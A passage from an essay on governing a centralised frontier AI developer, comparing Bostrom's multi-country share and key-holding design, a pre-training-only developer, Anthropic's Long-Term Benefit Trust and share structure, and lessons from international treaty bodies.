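The host government would have much more direct power, since it could block a product or halt research. Other governments could keep the company's products out of their own markets and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom suggests that they could also hold cryptographic keys. Suppose nine countries have one key each, and the data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending a signal. Any six countries could then shut the company down by staying silent, even if they owned no shares.

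Offering shares would still help reduce conflict. A government that expected to profit from the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it, and rich investors in the host country would probably resist nationalisation. Bostrom doesn't claim that this would be enough to make China give up its own projects today.

### Centralising only pre-training

One proposal would make a central developer easier to restrain by limiting its work to pre-training a model and testing that model for catastrophic risks. At least six rival companies would then adapt the model, build products with it and sell access. They would compete on price and quality but not on the size of pre-training runs. The proposal doesn't specify who would own the developer, so a government could combine it with any of the other designs.

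The boundary between the stages would be hard to enforce. The developer has to train its models further to test them properly, and the proposal also lets it build agents for AI research. It could therefore have the world's best AI research agents for its own use, possibly months before its customers had anything similar. The companies could also add a lot of ability after pre-training. For example, extra reinforcement learning contributed to Gemini Deep Think's olympiad result. Companies might therefore race at that stage instead.

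Somebody would also have to decide where to keep the model's weights. If every company received a copy, a thief could try to steal the weights from at least six more places. If the developer kept the only copy and the companies adapted the model on its computers, the developer could watch their work and cut off any company's access. Requiring the developer to offer every company the same terms would help, but an independent regulator would have to enforce that.

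### Anthropic as a test of formal safeguards

Anthropic has no monopoly, but it has unusually elaborate rules about who controls it. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading on 19 November, divides power as follows:

| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
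|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | Vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the other directors | Elect or remove the Trust's directors |
| Employees, through special shares | Vote on certain limited matters | Use those shares on anything else |
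| Public shareholders | Divide the other 49.9% of the votes | Outvote the founders when most of them agree |

The Trust is supposed to have five members with no financial interest in the company. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the members could not order it to stop, but they could replace directors until the board was willing to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. The founders can defeat any merger put to a general shareholder vote. The board normally has to approve a merger first, so the directors chosen by the Trust could also block one.

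A vacancy can weaken the Trust considerably. In early October, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the Trust's directors could have lost to the managers they were supposed to oversee.

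The founders' control can lapse too. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the split among ordinary shares, so other shareholders could then affect the result. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their holding company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

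But the Trust's power isn't permanent either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule it together. In June, before the new share structure, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. The agreement that governs it was not public in October, so outsiders could not easily judge how secure the Trust was. Needing employees' support still constrains the founders, though less than a permanent veto would.

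Legal powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's trustees might meet similar resistance if they tried to stop a profitable model.

If a developer had a monopoly, its employees would have no rival to join. That would make it easier for a board to restrain the managers, but harder for employees to resist a bad board.

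### Lessons from international regulators

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks at how international bodies for trade, climate and other matters have fared. It is about regulators, so not all of its lessons apply to an organisation that builds AI itself.

Any design that needs a treaty could be slow to set up. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. Negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Intelsat's interim agreement took only two years, partly because few countries were involved. At current growth rates, the computing power used to train frontier models would rise 25-fold in that time. Bostrom's model could start much sooner because companies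 already know how to sell shares.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without the Senate's approval. MAGIC would suffer most from this problem, because its ban is very strict and every country capable of training a large model would have to accept it. Forethought's design needs only nine countries to start, but they could stop China from building its own models only by persuading it with trade sanctions or a share of the profits.

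A single institution may also have no replacement if it fails, and it gives lobbyists one obvious target. Having many institutions doesn't always prevent capture, because powerful countries and companies can best afford to send people to every meeting. Capture would be more dangerous in a developer than in a regulator, because a company that captured a regulator could escape the rules, but one that captured the only developer would also control its models.

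The advantages of centralised regulation apply less well to a central developer. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. A regulator needs such influence to restrain powerful companies, but a developer with that much influence would be harder for outsiders to control. A single regulator also saves countries from paying for several sets of experts and meetings. A single developer would avoid duplication too, but might lose rival approaches to research.

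Cihon and colleagues suggest planning for change through regular renegotiation or clauses that end an arrangement on a set date. Intelsat's interim agreement worked this way. Forethought's draft treaty also provides for a permanent agreement later, but its interim rules could last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the US might have had majority control over the world's most powerful technology for years, and the other members might have little left to bargain with. Their position would be stronger if the treaty automatically reduced the American vote on a date before anyone expected AGI.
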